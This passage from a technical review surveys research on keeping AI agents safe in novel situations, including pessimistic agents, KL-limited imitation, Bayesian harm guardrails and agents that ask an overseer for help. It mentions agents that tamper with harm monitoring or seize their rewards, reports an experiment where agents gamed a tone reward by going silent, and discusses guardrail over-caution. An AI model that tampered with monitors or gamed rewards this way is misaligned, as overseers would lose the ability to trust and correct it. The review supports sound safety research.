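As long as $E$ hasn't happened, no observation can distinguish the true model from its copy, so the ratio between their probabilities stays at its starting value, $c_E$. The true model's probability is also unlikely ever to fall far, since for any $c$ above 1, the chance that it drops to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$. The copy therefore probably keeps a reasonable share of the agent's belief. Once $\beta$ is large enough that the models outside $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ have a smaller combined probability than the copy, $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ must include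 the copy. Any plan that causes $E$ immediately then has a worst case of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers.

The third model in the table plays a similar role for archiving. It has a probability of 0.03, so the agent has to consider it whenever $\beta$ is at least 0.97.

Nobody has to tell the agent what $E$ is. If the last copy of something customers wrote has never disappeared, the agent probably won't be the first to cause that, even if nobody has decided whether such things count as "records". This is an advantage over the methods in earlier sections, which need either labels for the concept or a list of possible rules.

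But the required pessimism can be extreme. The product $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the starting probability of the doomsday copy. If that is 0.001, the agent needs $\beta = 0.99999$ to keep the chance of failure below 1%, and at $\beta = 0.98$ the bound gives no assurance. Cohen and Hutter point out that the overseer could raise the probability of the true model by choosing the agent's first actions, before the agent starts to act alone.

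If the agent's models can represent what the overseer would never do, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very likely never do those things either. But it doesn't simply copy the overseer. In one example, the overseer chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is.

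### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem requires the true world-model to be among the models the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter can make this plausible by including every model a program could run within generous limits on time and memory, but then nobody can compute what the agent should do. They hoped practical approximations would keep some of the benefits. If the set is smaller, MIRI's objection that it won't contain the true model applies again.

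A program within the same limits must also be able to detect the event from the agent's own history of actions and observations. If the agent records only when somebody last opened each file, deleting the network may look identical to deleting an old log, in which case the agent can't tell that deleting the network is a new event.

This approach does not protect against a harm that has happened before. Suppose the overseer once chose to delete the only copy of a customer's messages. The doomsday copy for that event predicted zero reward from then on, and the rewards that followed proved it wrong. One bad decision by the overseer therefore does damage and also removes the agent's reason to avoid repeating it.

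Finally, the proof applies equally to good events. The first backup to a better storage system and the first deletion on 29 February are both unprecedented. The more pessimistic the agent is, the more of these harmless new events it avoids or refers to the overseer. Asking can help, because once the overseer has caused an event without disaster, the agent has evidence that it is safe.

### Imitators in novel situations

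A more common way to restrain an agent is to keep it close to a model trained to imitate people. Developers of language models often do this by penalizing the KL divergence between the two, which measures how much evidence the agent's actions would give an observer, on average, that the agent rather than the imitator chose them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argued in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this restraint is weak when the agent meets something new.

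Suppose the overseer would never delete a trained network, but the imitator has never seen such a network and so gives deletion a 1% chance. An agent that also deletes networks 1% of the time is at zero distance from the imitator but infinite distance from the overseer, because it does something the overseer never would.

A reward-seeking agent can do much more than copy the imitator's 1%. The proof resembles the one about doomsday copies, because the imitator, like the pessimistic agent that expects a disaster, gives weight to models that change after an unprecedented event. For every model of the overseer, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event $E$ and then does whatever earns the most reward. If $E$ and the reward are simple to describe, this second model is only a slightly longer program, so an imitator that favours short programs must give it a meaningful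 probability. After $E$, the agent can therefore switch to maximising reward with a total KL divergence from the imitator of roughly the extra program length in bits.

More training data does little to deter the agent from making this switch. Extra data helps only by making unprecedented events more complicated to describe, and the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

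Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model from 2023. Their agent played a teacher and received reward when a student, played by Mixtral, replied in a positive tone. They limited the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 10 nats, an agent can reliably do something that Mixtral would do with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The agents mostly learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5 out of 1. Falling silent used up most of the allowed divergence, and staying silent added little more. GPT-3.5 rated Mixtral's own teaching above that of the 20-nat agents in 89% of comparisons.

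This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the team kept only six trained agents, after discarding a seventh that learned too little, and silence is much simpler than the elaborate plans the theorem allows. The experiment does show that an agent can turn an imitator's slight uncertainty into regular behavior.

The proposed remedy is to imitate pessimistically. Take the overseer-models that are still plausible, and allow each action only the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

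| Overseer-model | Delete | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest | 0 | 0.4 |

The imitator archives with probability 0.4 and uses the remaining 0.6 to ask for help. If the true overseer-model is in the set, no action gets a higher probability than the overseer would give it, so staying close to this imitator means staying at least as close to the overseer. Cohen and colleagues called the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". They had no practical way to build such an imitator. They considered an ensemble of models a possible step towards it, but hesitated to recommend one where a catastrophe was possible, unless there were strong reasons to think that it covered every relevant possibility. (The next section turns to guarantees about overseers, including some that don't need Bayesian inference.)

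### Bounding the probability of harm

Worst-case reasoning can also be part of a guardrail, a separate check that blocks another system's dangerous actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. A majority vote can miss a danger if the correct member is in the minority, but the highest estimate of harm on the committee is never lower than the correct member's.

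The guardrail ignores the least plausible theories. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. Suppose the theories are the server agent's three models, and the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 15% chance of destroying a customer record. Deleting the network would destroy one under the second and third models, which have a combined probability of 10%, so a guardrail that used the average probability of harm would allow it. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the worst-case guardrail keeps the first two models and blocks the deletion, which is certain to cause harm under the second. It allows archiving, which is harmless under both. With $\alpha = 0.02$, it also keeps the third model and blocks archiving too.

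Bengio and colleagues proved that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guardrail's estimate is never below the true probability of harm, even if the source of the cases changes. For example, if the true theory's starting probability is 0.03 and the designer wants 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0015. They also gave a simpler bound for data that always come from the same source, but it holds only after some unknown number of observations, which makes it less useful for novel cases.

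They tested the guardrails on a game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown average rewards. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game, so the most rewarding options were also the most dangerous. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with $\alpha$ near zero blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it blocked too little, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. In this game, the worst-case rule had a provable bound but no clear practical advantage, except at settings where the agent could hardly act.

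The game also showed that a risk threshold for single actions can still allow a large total risk. If each action has a 10% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful outcome in 25 actions is about 93%. A server agent that made 1,000 deletions, each with a 0.01% chance of destroying a record, would have nearly a 10% chance of destroying at least one.

An agent could also interfere with the reports of harm. One theory might be that harm is what actually happens to customers, and another that it is whatever the monitoring system records. The two theories make the same predictions until the monitoring fails, so data alone can't separate them before then. A guardrail with a small enough $\alpha$ probably keeps both theories, and can block a first attempt at tampering if tampering is harm under the first theory. Cohen and Hutter earlier made a similar, informal argument about agents that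 might seize control of their own rewards.

Bengio and colleagues listed unsolved problems, including how to limit over-caution, how to find the most alarming plausible theory quickly, and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in the guardrail's estimates.

### Towards a guardrail that somebody could train

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, as such a guardrail. If some interpretations of an instruction suggest harm, it could point to the safest option. Novel cases can pose a technical problem, because a system's estimates of what would follow from a situation become unreliable or undefined when it considers that situation almost impossible. The proposal therefore allows the guardrail to reject questions with very improbable premises, particularly where harm could result.

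*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a formal argument for the predictor inside this system. The predictor's training data distinguish facts from claims, so a manager's remark that old networks are worthless would be recorded as the manager's claim. The guardrail withholds an answer if the estimated probability of harm from giving it is too far above that from staying silent. That comparison would suit the server agent, because doing nothing about a full disk also carries a risk.

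The predictor is meant to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which averages over theories, whereas the committee rule uses the most alarming one. The 2026 argument concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Predictors like this should be rare, and training shouldn't favour them because it never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. The paper proves that, under assumptions about how training behaves, the chance of ending up with one is small. LawZero, the research organisation where Bengio and several of his co-authors work, describes the result as "not an absolute guarantee".

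The argument excludes honest mistakes from too little data, and its standard of safety depends on what the predictor could reasonably infer, which may differ from the truth. If nothing in the data suggests that a trained network can preserve what customers wrote, an honest predictor could rate deleting the network as safe.

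## Asking an overseer, with proofs about harm and the number of questions

An overseer may know things that the agent's data leave out, such as that the trained network holds the last trace of what customers wrote. An agent that asked about everything would be about as safe as its overseer but would save no work. Ideally, it would ask often at first and less as it learned, without ever making an irreparable mistake. Cohen and Hutter proved that their pessimistic agent's rate of asking eventually falls to zero, but they did not prove how soon. Other researchers have found explicit limits on both the harm and the number of questions.

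### Traps and a sane overseer

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies environments with traps. A trap is a state that does such lasting damage that an agent's regret keeps growing in proportion to time after entering it. In a simple example, an agent earns one point per round as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves to a second state and earns nothing from then on. In a mirror-image environment, *b* is safe and *a* leads to the trap. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can only find out by taking an action that might trap it, so no algorithm does well in both.

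Most reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming there are no traps, or that the agent gets a fresh start after each attempt. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed under these assumptions for general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Kosoy's agent can instead delegate any round to its overseer, who then acts in its place while it watches. The overseer can be mediocre as long as they are "sane", meaning that they never take an action that leads into a trap and always have more than some small probability $\epsilon$ of taking the best long-term action.

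The agent starts with a finite list of $N$ hypotheses. Each describes both how the environment works and how the overseer behaves in it. The agent then repeats three steps:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis on the list gives the overseer some chance of taking that action. If any hypothesis says the overseer never would, the agent delegates.
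3. After each round, it updates its beliefs and drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

The second step is to infer which actions are safe from the overseer's behavior. A sane overseer never enters a trap, so any action the overseer sometimes takes must be safe.

Suppose the server agent keeps finding old networks and has two equally likely hypotheses about them. Under the first, the networks are useless, and the overseer deletes 20% of them and archives the rest. Under the second, they are customer records, and the overseer archives them all. The agent may archive a network without asking, because both hypotheses allow that, but it has to delegate when it wants to delete one. A single deletion by the overseer refutes the second hypothesis. Each network the overseer archives instead multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 0.8. With $\eta = 0.01$,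 the agent drops the first hypothesis after 21 delegations that all end in archiving.

The number of delegations is limited because each one gives the agent information. With $N$ hypotheses, the agent's initial uncertainty is $\ln N$, and a delegation removes an amount of order $\eta\epsilon$ on average, so the expected number of delegations is of order $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$. Ignoring constants, this is about 1,400 for 16 hypotheses with $\eta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$. Raising the threshold $\eta$ would reduce the number but make the agent more likely to drop the true hypothesis. Kosoy bounds that risk by $\eta(N-1)$, which is 15% in this example.

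If $\eta$ is chosen to balance the two risks, the number of delegations grows with the fourth root of the agent's planning horizon, and the average regret per round shrinks at the same rate. For a horizon of a million rounds, that suggests about 32 delegations and a regret of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the worst-case bounds also contain a factor of $N^{3/2}$, among others. With $N = 100$ hypotheses, this factor alone is 1,000, so the horizon would have to be about $10^{20}$ rounds for the regret bound to fall to 0.01.

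The agent can come to outperform its overseer, because Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy. But the true hypothesis has to be on the list, and the proof covers only environments with finitely many states.

### Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) wanted a guarantee that didn't rely on Bayesian inference, which is often intractable in complex environments. They also wanted it to cover agents that never see exactly the same situation twice.

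On each of $T$ steps, their agent observes a case $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks its overseer. If it asks, the overseer's action $\pi^m(x_t)$ is what happens. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. "Catastrophe" here means any irreparable harm. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through all $T$ steps safely, and the agent's regret is how far its probability falls short of the overseer's:

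$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Learning theorists usually require only that the average loss per step approach zero, which is too weak here because tiny risks add up over many steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore require that the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both approach zero as the number of steps, $T$, grows.

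The agent never observes its payoffs. This is realistic, because people see whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. The agent's only feedback is the overseer's answers, so it needs some way to apply an answer about one case to another. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that for some constant $L$ and any two cases $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

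Applying the overseer's answer for one file to a similar file adds little risk. If $L = 1$ and the files are 0.05 apart, reusing the answer adds at most five percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

### Why an overseer and similarity are not enough

Even with this assumption, some problems require any agent to ask constantly. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of steps on which an agent asks falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that, in the worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the overseer would certainly have avoided.

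Their proof uses cases that are numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They divide this range into equal sections and flip a coin for each to decide which of two actions is safe there. The safe action has a payoff of 1 throughout the section. The wrong action also has a payoff of 1 at the edges, but its payoff falls towards the middle as steeply as $L$ allows. Because both actions are harmless at the edges, the agent can't use the right answer in one section to work out the answer in the next, and it can only guess in any section where it has never asked.

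Suppose there are 100,000 sections, and the agent takes a million steps and asks 10,000 questions. The agent asks no questions in at least 90,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. With $L = 1$, each wrong action has at most a 0.000005 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent takes so many wrong actions that the overall chance is about 68%.

The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. If there are too few sections, the agent can ask about all of them. If there are as many sections as steps, the sections are so narrow that even an agent that is always wrong avoids catastrophe with probability at least about $e^{-L/2}$, or 61% for $L = 1$.

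The construction also depends on an overseer whose policy can be arbitrarily complicated, with a separate coin flip setting it in each section. Plaut and colleagues' positive result rules this out by assuming that the overseer's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. A class meets this condition if it has finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. It also meets the condition if it has finite VC dimension and the cases are "smooth", meaning that no region is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it would be if cases were spread evenly.

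Rules such as "delete anything unopened for more than $\theta$ days" show why smoothness matters. They have a VC dimension of 1, but if $\theta$ can be any real number, their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep choosing ages from the middle of the range still in doubt. With smooth cases, the adversary can't choose ages that precisely.

### The algorithm

Plaut and colleagues combine a standard learning method called Hedge with a rule for asking about unfamiliar cases. In the version for two actions, such as "delete" and "keep", the agent proceeds as follows:

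1. It replaces the class of policies with a finite set that approximates it, and gives every policy in the set the same weight.
2. On each step, it asks the overseer with probability $p$, however familiar the case looks. It then lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently from the overseer.
3. If it doesn't ask at random, it draws a policy according to the weights and sees which action that policy proposes.
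4. It looks through the cases it has previously asked about because they were unfamiliar, and finds the nearest one in which the overseer chose the proposed action. If that case is farther away than a distance $r$, the agent asks, follows the answer and stores it.
5. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The fourth step is more careful than an ordinary novelty detector because it considers only past cases with the same action. On the server agent's two rescaled measurements, the trained network's nearest neighbour is the scanned contracts, at a distance of 0.77. But the overseer kept the contracts, so they are no evidence that deleting the network would be safe. If the drawn policy proposes deletion, the relevant neighbour is the duplicate log, at a distance of about 1.0.

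When there are more than two actions, the agent runs a copy of the algorithm for each one to predict whether the overseer would choose it. The agent asks the overseer when any copy would ask, or when no copy predicts "yes".

Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes, where a mistake is a departure from what the overseer would do, and the distance rule limits how much risk each mistake adds. Whenever the agent acts alone, the overseer has chosen the same action in a case no more than $r$ away, so by local generalization the action adds at most $Lr$ to the risk. The total regret is therefore at most $Lr$ times the number of mistakes.

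### What the bounds amount to

If each case consists of $n$ measurements, the settings Plaut and colleagues chose give a regret of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and a number of questions of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. The table gives both for a million steps, ignoring logarithms and constants and setting $L$, $\sigma$ and the dimension of the policy class to 1.

| | One measurement | Ten measurements |
|---|---|---|
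| Distance beyond which the agent asks | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Share of steps with a random question | 10% | 72% |
| Mistakes | 100 | 2 |
| Greatest cost of one mistake | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Bound on questions | 100,000 | 720,000 |
| Bound on regret | 0.01 | 0.5 |

When each case is described by one measurement, the agent makes many mistakes that each do little harm. With ten measurements, it asks so often that it makes only about two mistakes, but either could be very harmful. Covering ten dimensions with cases only 0.0001 apart would take far more questions than anyone could answer, so the agent has to treat much more distant cases as familiar.

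These are upper bounds. An agent whose files fall into a few tight clusters would ask far fewer questions about unfamiliar cases, and it might make fewer mistakes. However, it would still ask the random questions at the stated rate unless its designer accepted a weaker guarantee.

The missing factors can also make the bounds much worse. The bound on questions includes the greatest distance between any two cases, raised to the power $n$. If ten measurements each run from 0 to 1, that distance can be $\sqrt{10}$, and its tenth power is 100,000. The bound is then far above a million, so it doesn't limit how many questions an agent can ask in a million steps. A single factor of the logarithm of a million, about 14, is enough to raise the ten-measurement regret bound above 1, which makes it uninformative.

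Both guarantees improve slowly with time. With ten measurements, the agent would need about $10^{42}$ steps to reach the figures in the one-measurement column. Computation is another obstacle, because the agent has to keep a weight for every policy in its finite set. With one measurement and a VC dimension of 1, the set may contain 410,000 policies, and with a VC dimension of 3 it may contain about $7 \times 10^{16}$.

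The theorem shows that asking for help can in principle make up for the danger of irreparable mistakes without making the agent depend on its overseer forever. In practice, this is reassuring only when a few measurements capture everything that matters.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee limits only how much worse the agent does than the overseer. An overseer with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on each step has only a 37% chance of getting through a million steps without one, and an agent with a regret of 0.01 might have a 36% chance. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have an overseer who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such person exists. The overseer must also follow a fixed policy that depends only on the agent's description of each case, because no policy in the class can match an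 overseer who treats two files with identical measurements differently.

Local generalization is a much stronger assumption for a constraint than it first appears. In the earlier lawsuit example, the company must keep every file last opened between 120 and 150 days ago. Suppose deleting one of these files is certain to be catastrophic, while deleting a file just outside the range is harmless. If the agent records ages in whole days and divides them by 365, the payoff of "delete" drops from 1 to 0 over a distance of $1/365$, so $L$ must be at least 365. The regret bound of 0.01 then becomes 3.65, which is useless because the difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. If ages can be any real number, no finite $L$ is large enough.

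Many firm prohibitions have sharp boundaries like this. In the extreme case, the payoff is 1 if the agent does what the overseer would do and 0 otherwise, so one mistake is enough to fail. Plaut and colleagues proved that success is then impossible, even with smooth cases and a finite VC dimension. Their algorithm suits harms that shrink as a case gets closer to one the overseer has settled.

Describing the cases better can sometimes make the assumption hold. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer rose abruptly at 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would still look similar to an agent that measured only size, but a more nuanced description would place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this description or the value of $L$, as long as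 it can find the correct distance to the nearest relevant case. The paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which is still a major open problem. The theorem therefore doesn't protect the trained network from an agent whose only record of each file is when somebody last opened it.

The third assumption is again realizability, meaning that the overseer's policy must belong to the class the agent was given. Being wrong about this is less serious here than in KWIK learning, where an agent with the wrong hypotheses can be confidently mistaken with no limit on the harm. The limit of $Lr$ on the harm from one mistake relies only on local generalization, so it still holds if the class is badly chosen, but the limit on the number of mistakes may not. With one measurement and a million steps, the agent could in theory make a million mistakes, each causing up to 0.0001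 of harm, and the overall guarantee would be lost.

### When mistakes change what comes next

The 2024 paper evaluated the agent and the overseer on the same sequence of cases, and only by whether a catastrophe occurred. A useful agent also has to get work done, and its actions affect which situations it faces later. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could earn high reward in such an environment, with no resets and a shrinking rate of questions.

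The 2025 follow-up solved this problem for Markov decision processes, in which each action earns a reward and leads to a new state with certain probabilities, and some states may be impossible to leave. Plaut and colleagues compare two runs from the same starting point, one by the agent and one by the overseer. Many earlier guarantees, including Cohen and Hutter's guarantee about reward, measure the agent's performance only from the situation it has got itself into. The server agent would score well on such a measure if it destroyed the customer database and then ran the empty server perfectly. When the two runs are compared, its total reward would fall further and further below that of an overseer who still had the database.

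The proof builds the final algorithm from a learner that sees the overseer's action on every step. It first converts this learner into one that asks only at random, then adds a rule to ask whenever the nearest relevant case is too far away. The added rule gives a guarantee against catastrophe much like the one from 2024.

The last stage shows that the same algorithm, unchanged, also earns nearly as much reward as the overseer. This is surprising because an agent can often avoid catastrophe by doing nothing. The agent never sees its payoffs, so it behaves the same way whatever they are, and its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. One such function is the probability that the next state belongs to some chosen set. An agent that nearly matches the overseer for every set must visit much the same states. Its regret then comes from being in worse states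 and from choosing worse actions in them, and the guarantee limits both. If its total regret in the catastrophe problem is at most $R$, its regret in reward is at most $(T+1)R$.

The bounds on lost reward and on questions are both of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For a million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms, each bound is about 32,000 with one measurement and 530,000 with ten. Since each step is worth at most one point, the agent could lose about 3% of the maximum reward with one measurement and 53% with ten. The limit on questions is lower than in 2024, but with one measurement the bound on catastrophe is weaker, at about 0.03 instead of 0.01.

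These bounds are weak mainly because of the number of dimensions, not because mistakes can be irreversible. According to Plaut and colleagues, Ortner and Ryabko found a regret bound with the same exponent in 2012 for environments where an agent can recover from every mistake. Plaut and colleagues describe their own bounds as barely sublinear when $n$ is large, and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent a set of examples before it starts, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

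### Experiments with agents that call an expert

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tried a less formal version of the same idea in *When to Ask for Help*. They trained agents on simulated control tasks with states the agents couldn't escape alone, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table. The agents learned to detect and avoid these states, and to ask for help if they entered one anyway. They needed less experience and fewer interventions than agents trained with existing methods. But this kind of help arrives after the mistake, so it doesn't work when a human can't undo the damage, such as when an agent has permanently deleted a database.

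*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents could ask for help in time. It used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, where reaching it earned 10 points, then tested them with the coin in a random place. The agents often ran past the coin to the end of the level. As in the tank story, two things had always gone together in training, here the coin and the end of the level, and the agents had learned the wrong one.

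Trinh and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and compared several rules for deciding when to call a supervisor. Asking for help consistently improved performance. However, with rules that relied on the agent's internal state, the agent called the supervisor only after it had made a mistake.

Further tests suggested that this happened because the agent's internal state didn't represent the coin at all. During training, the agent could earn full reward by running to the right, so it didn't need to track the coin. A rule based on that state would therefore treat a level with the coin in a new place like any other level. In the theorems' terms, the distance to the nearest familiar case is small even though the right action has changed. This is direct evidence that the distance assumption can fail in a trained agent, at least in one game and for agents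 that learned only from reward. A system trained on broader data might represent more features that its current task doesn't require.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, made the problem harder by giving the agent no access to experts during training. At test time, the environment changes, and the agent must decide when to act alone and when to hand control to an expert, either a human or another AI system. Each handover counts against the agent. They call this problem "Learning to Yield and Request Control" and released a benchmark for it, YRC-Bench, with tasks from several domains and simulated experts.

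This differs from the setting of the theorems, where the agent learns from the overseer's answers for as long as it operates. In YRC-Bench, the designer has to choose the agent's strategy for asking in advance, without seeing the new conditions or how much the expert helps in them. Danesh and colleagues therefore proposed a new way to validate strategies before testing, and they also compared learning methods. A company that deploys a server agent similarly has to decide how readily the agent should ask before anyone knows which unfamiliar files it will find.

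## Choosing the question and learning from the answer

The agents in the last section decided when to ask, but they always asked what the overseer would do in the present case. An agent that can choose its question may learn much more from each answer. The server agent could ask whether it may delete the trained network, whether the rule protects anything that preserves what customers wrote, or who trained the network. Knowing who trained the network might tell the agent a lot about it without affecting what the agent should do with it.

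### What a question is worth

A question is worth asking if the agent would act differently depending on the answer, so the question should distinguish between hypotheses that lead to different actions. Suppose the agent is sure that the network counts as a record, but doesn't know whether that is because it identifies customers or because it is the last copy. The agent should keep the network in either case, so finding out the reason won't help it decide.

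Decision theorists measure this with the expected value of information, which compares how well the agent expects to do after hearing the answer with how well it expects to do now. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the measure to agents that must either ask a question or commit to an action. Let $b$ be the agent's beliefs, $b_y$ its beliefs after hearing answer $y$ to question $q$, and $EU(a \mid b)$ the expected utility of action $a$. Then

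$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\,\max_a EU(a \mid b_y) \;-\; \max_a EU(a \mid b).$$

The agent subtracts the cost of asking, picks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question is worth its cost.

In the earlier example, losing records would cost the company $1,000,000 and keeping a useless file would cost $500. If the overseer always answers correctly, asking removes both risks, so the question is worth whatever the agent would otherwise expect to lose. Suppose asking takes $50 of somebody's time:

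| Probability that the network is a record | Best action without asking | Value of asking | Does the agent ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | keep | $25 | no |
| 1% | keep | $495 | yes |
| 0.01% | delete | $100 | yes |
| 0.001% | delete | $10 | no |

The last row is worrying because an agent that badly underestimates the probability deletes the network without asking. Extrapolation was risky for the same reason. The agent can avoid this by treating the rule as a firm constraint and ruling out deletion until the overseer allows it. Asking is then the only way to save the $500, so the question in the last row is worth almost $500, and the agent asks.

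Asking also has to be better than acting and letting the user object, so *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) counts the expected benefit of a user's correction as part of the value of acting. If the agent moves the network to archive storage, somebody can still tell it to move the network back, so there is little reason to ask first. There is more reason to ask before a deletion, because a correction can't undo it.

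Both methods look only one answer ahead, which can make useful questions seem worthless. Suppose the agent may delete the network only if the legal team and the data team both agree, and each has an independent 50% chance of agreeing. One team's approval isn't enough, so each question on its own has a value of zero and the agent never asks. But asking both teams is worth a quarter of $500, or $125, and the expected cost is $75 if the agent asks the second team only when the first agrees.

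### Comparing options that nobody wants

Inverse reward design treats a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wants, but it learns only from the designer's final choice of function. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaced this single choice with a series of small questions. In the paper's example, Alice is designing an assistant that buys flights. She prefers cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. In training, the assistant first picks a $6 flight with a stop, so she adds a penalty for stops. It then picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she thinks she has finished. But she has forgotten to penalize overnight flights, and the assistant later buys one.

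Alice's finished function shows only that she likes the $7 flight best. Under the active method, she instead chooses between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would lead to buying a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but picking the $8 one shows that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight. Comparisons like this can reveal much more than a single best choice, because ten candidate functions have only ten possible best choices but more than 3.6 million possible rankings.

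The method chooses the question with the highest expected information gain. If $w$ is Alice's answer and $r^*$ is the reward she really wants, the gain is

$$H(w) - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\left[H(w \mid r^*)\right],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about her answer. The second is how uncertain the answer would remain if the agent knew exactly what she wanted. If Alice would choose between two flights by tossing a coin whatever her tastes were, both terms equal one bit, and the question is worth nothing.

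Mindermann and colleagues tested this on a simulated flight shop and on a small grid where an agent had to approach some objects and avoid others. Simulated designers answered 20 questions, and the agents then acted in 100 new environments. Within five questions, even randomly chosen small comparisons led to better decisions than repeatedly asking for the best reward function from the whole list. Actively choosing the comparisons helped further and often recovered the true reward function. A method that used little computation, building each question one option at a time, did as well as a search through 10,000 random questions.

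The designers were simulated and made mistakes exactly as often as the agent assumed, which real designers might not. The agent also needed to assume the right form of reward function. When the true reward depended on combinations of features but the agent assumed a simple weighted sum, it became confident about the wrong function and performed badly.

The designer's answers also carry no information about a feature that never appears in training, such as lava in inverse reward design, and this limitation matters more for novel cases. If an overseer compares ways of deleting caches and logs, the agent learns nothing about neural networks. The agent has to show the overseer a network, or at least describe one. Mindermann and colleagues hoped to address this by also choosing the environments in which the agent asks its questions.

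### Questions that people can answer

The question that is most informative in theory may be one that nobody can answer well. Yudkowsky's patterns of pixels were an extreme case, but ordinary comparisons can also be hard. It is difficult to choose between two reward functions that differ in twenty ways, because some differences will favour one and some the other. Mindermann and colleagues therefore also designed questions in which Alice sets the weights of one or a few features while the rest stay fixed, perhaps by moving a slider and watching how the agent's behaviour changes.

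The formula for information gain should exclude confusing questions, because it subtracts the uncertainty due to Alice's unreliability. But this works only if the agent's model of Alice can predict what will confuse her. If the model assumes that she classifies pixel patterns as reliably as photographs, the patterns may still score highest. A question about a real item is usually safer than one about an item the agent has invented. The server agent can search the company's files for one that its hypotheses classify differently, as long as it has hypotheses that differ in a useful way.

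### Training classifiers to disagree

Most learning methods produce one hypothesis. Arbital's page on ambiguous inductions suggested blocking the concept a system has learned and checking whether the system can learn a substantially different one from the same examples. The page also suggested looking for features that the positive examples share but the learned concept ignores.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, built a practical method of this kind, DivDis. Suppose the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier could rely on either the animal or the background. DivDis trains one neural network with several "heads", each of which makes its own prediction. All heads must fit the labelled photographs, but they must also make different predictions on a set of new, unlabelled ones. For heads $f_1, \ldots, f_N$, the training procedure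 minimises

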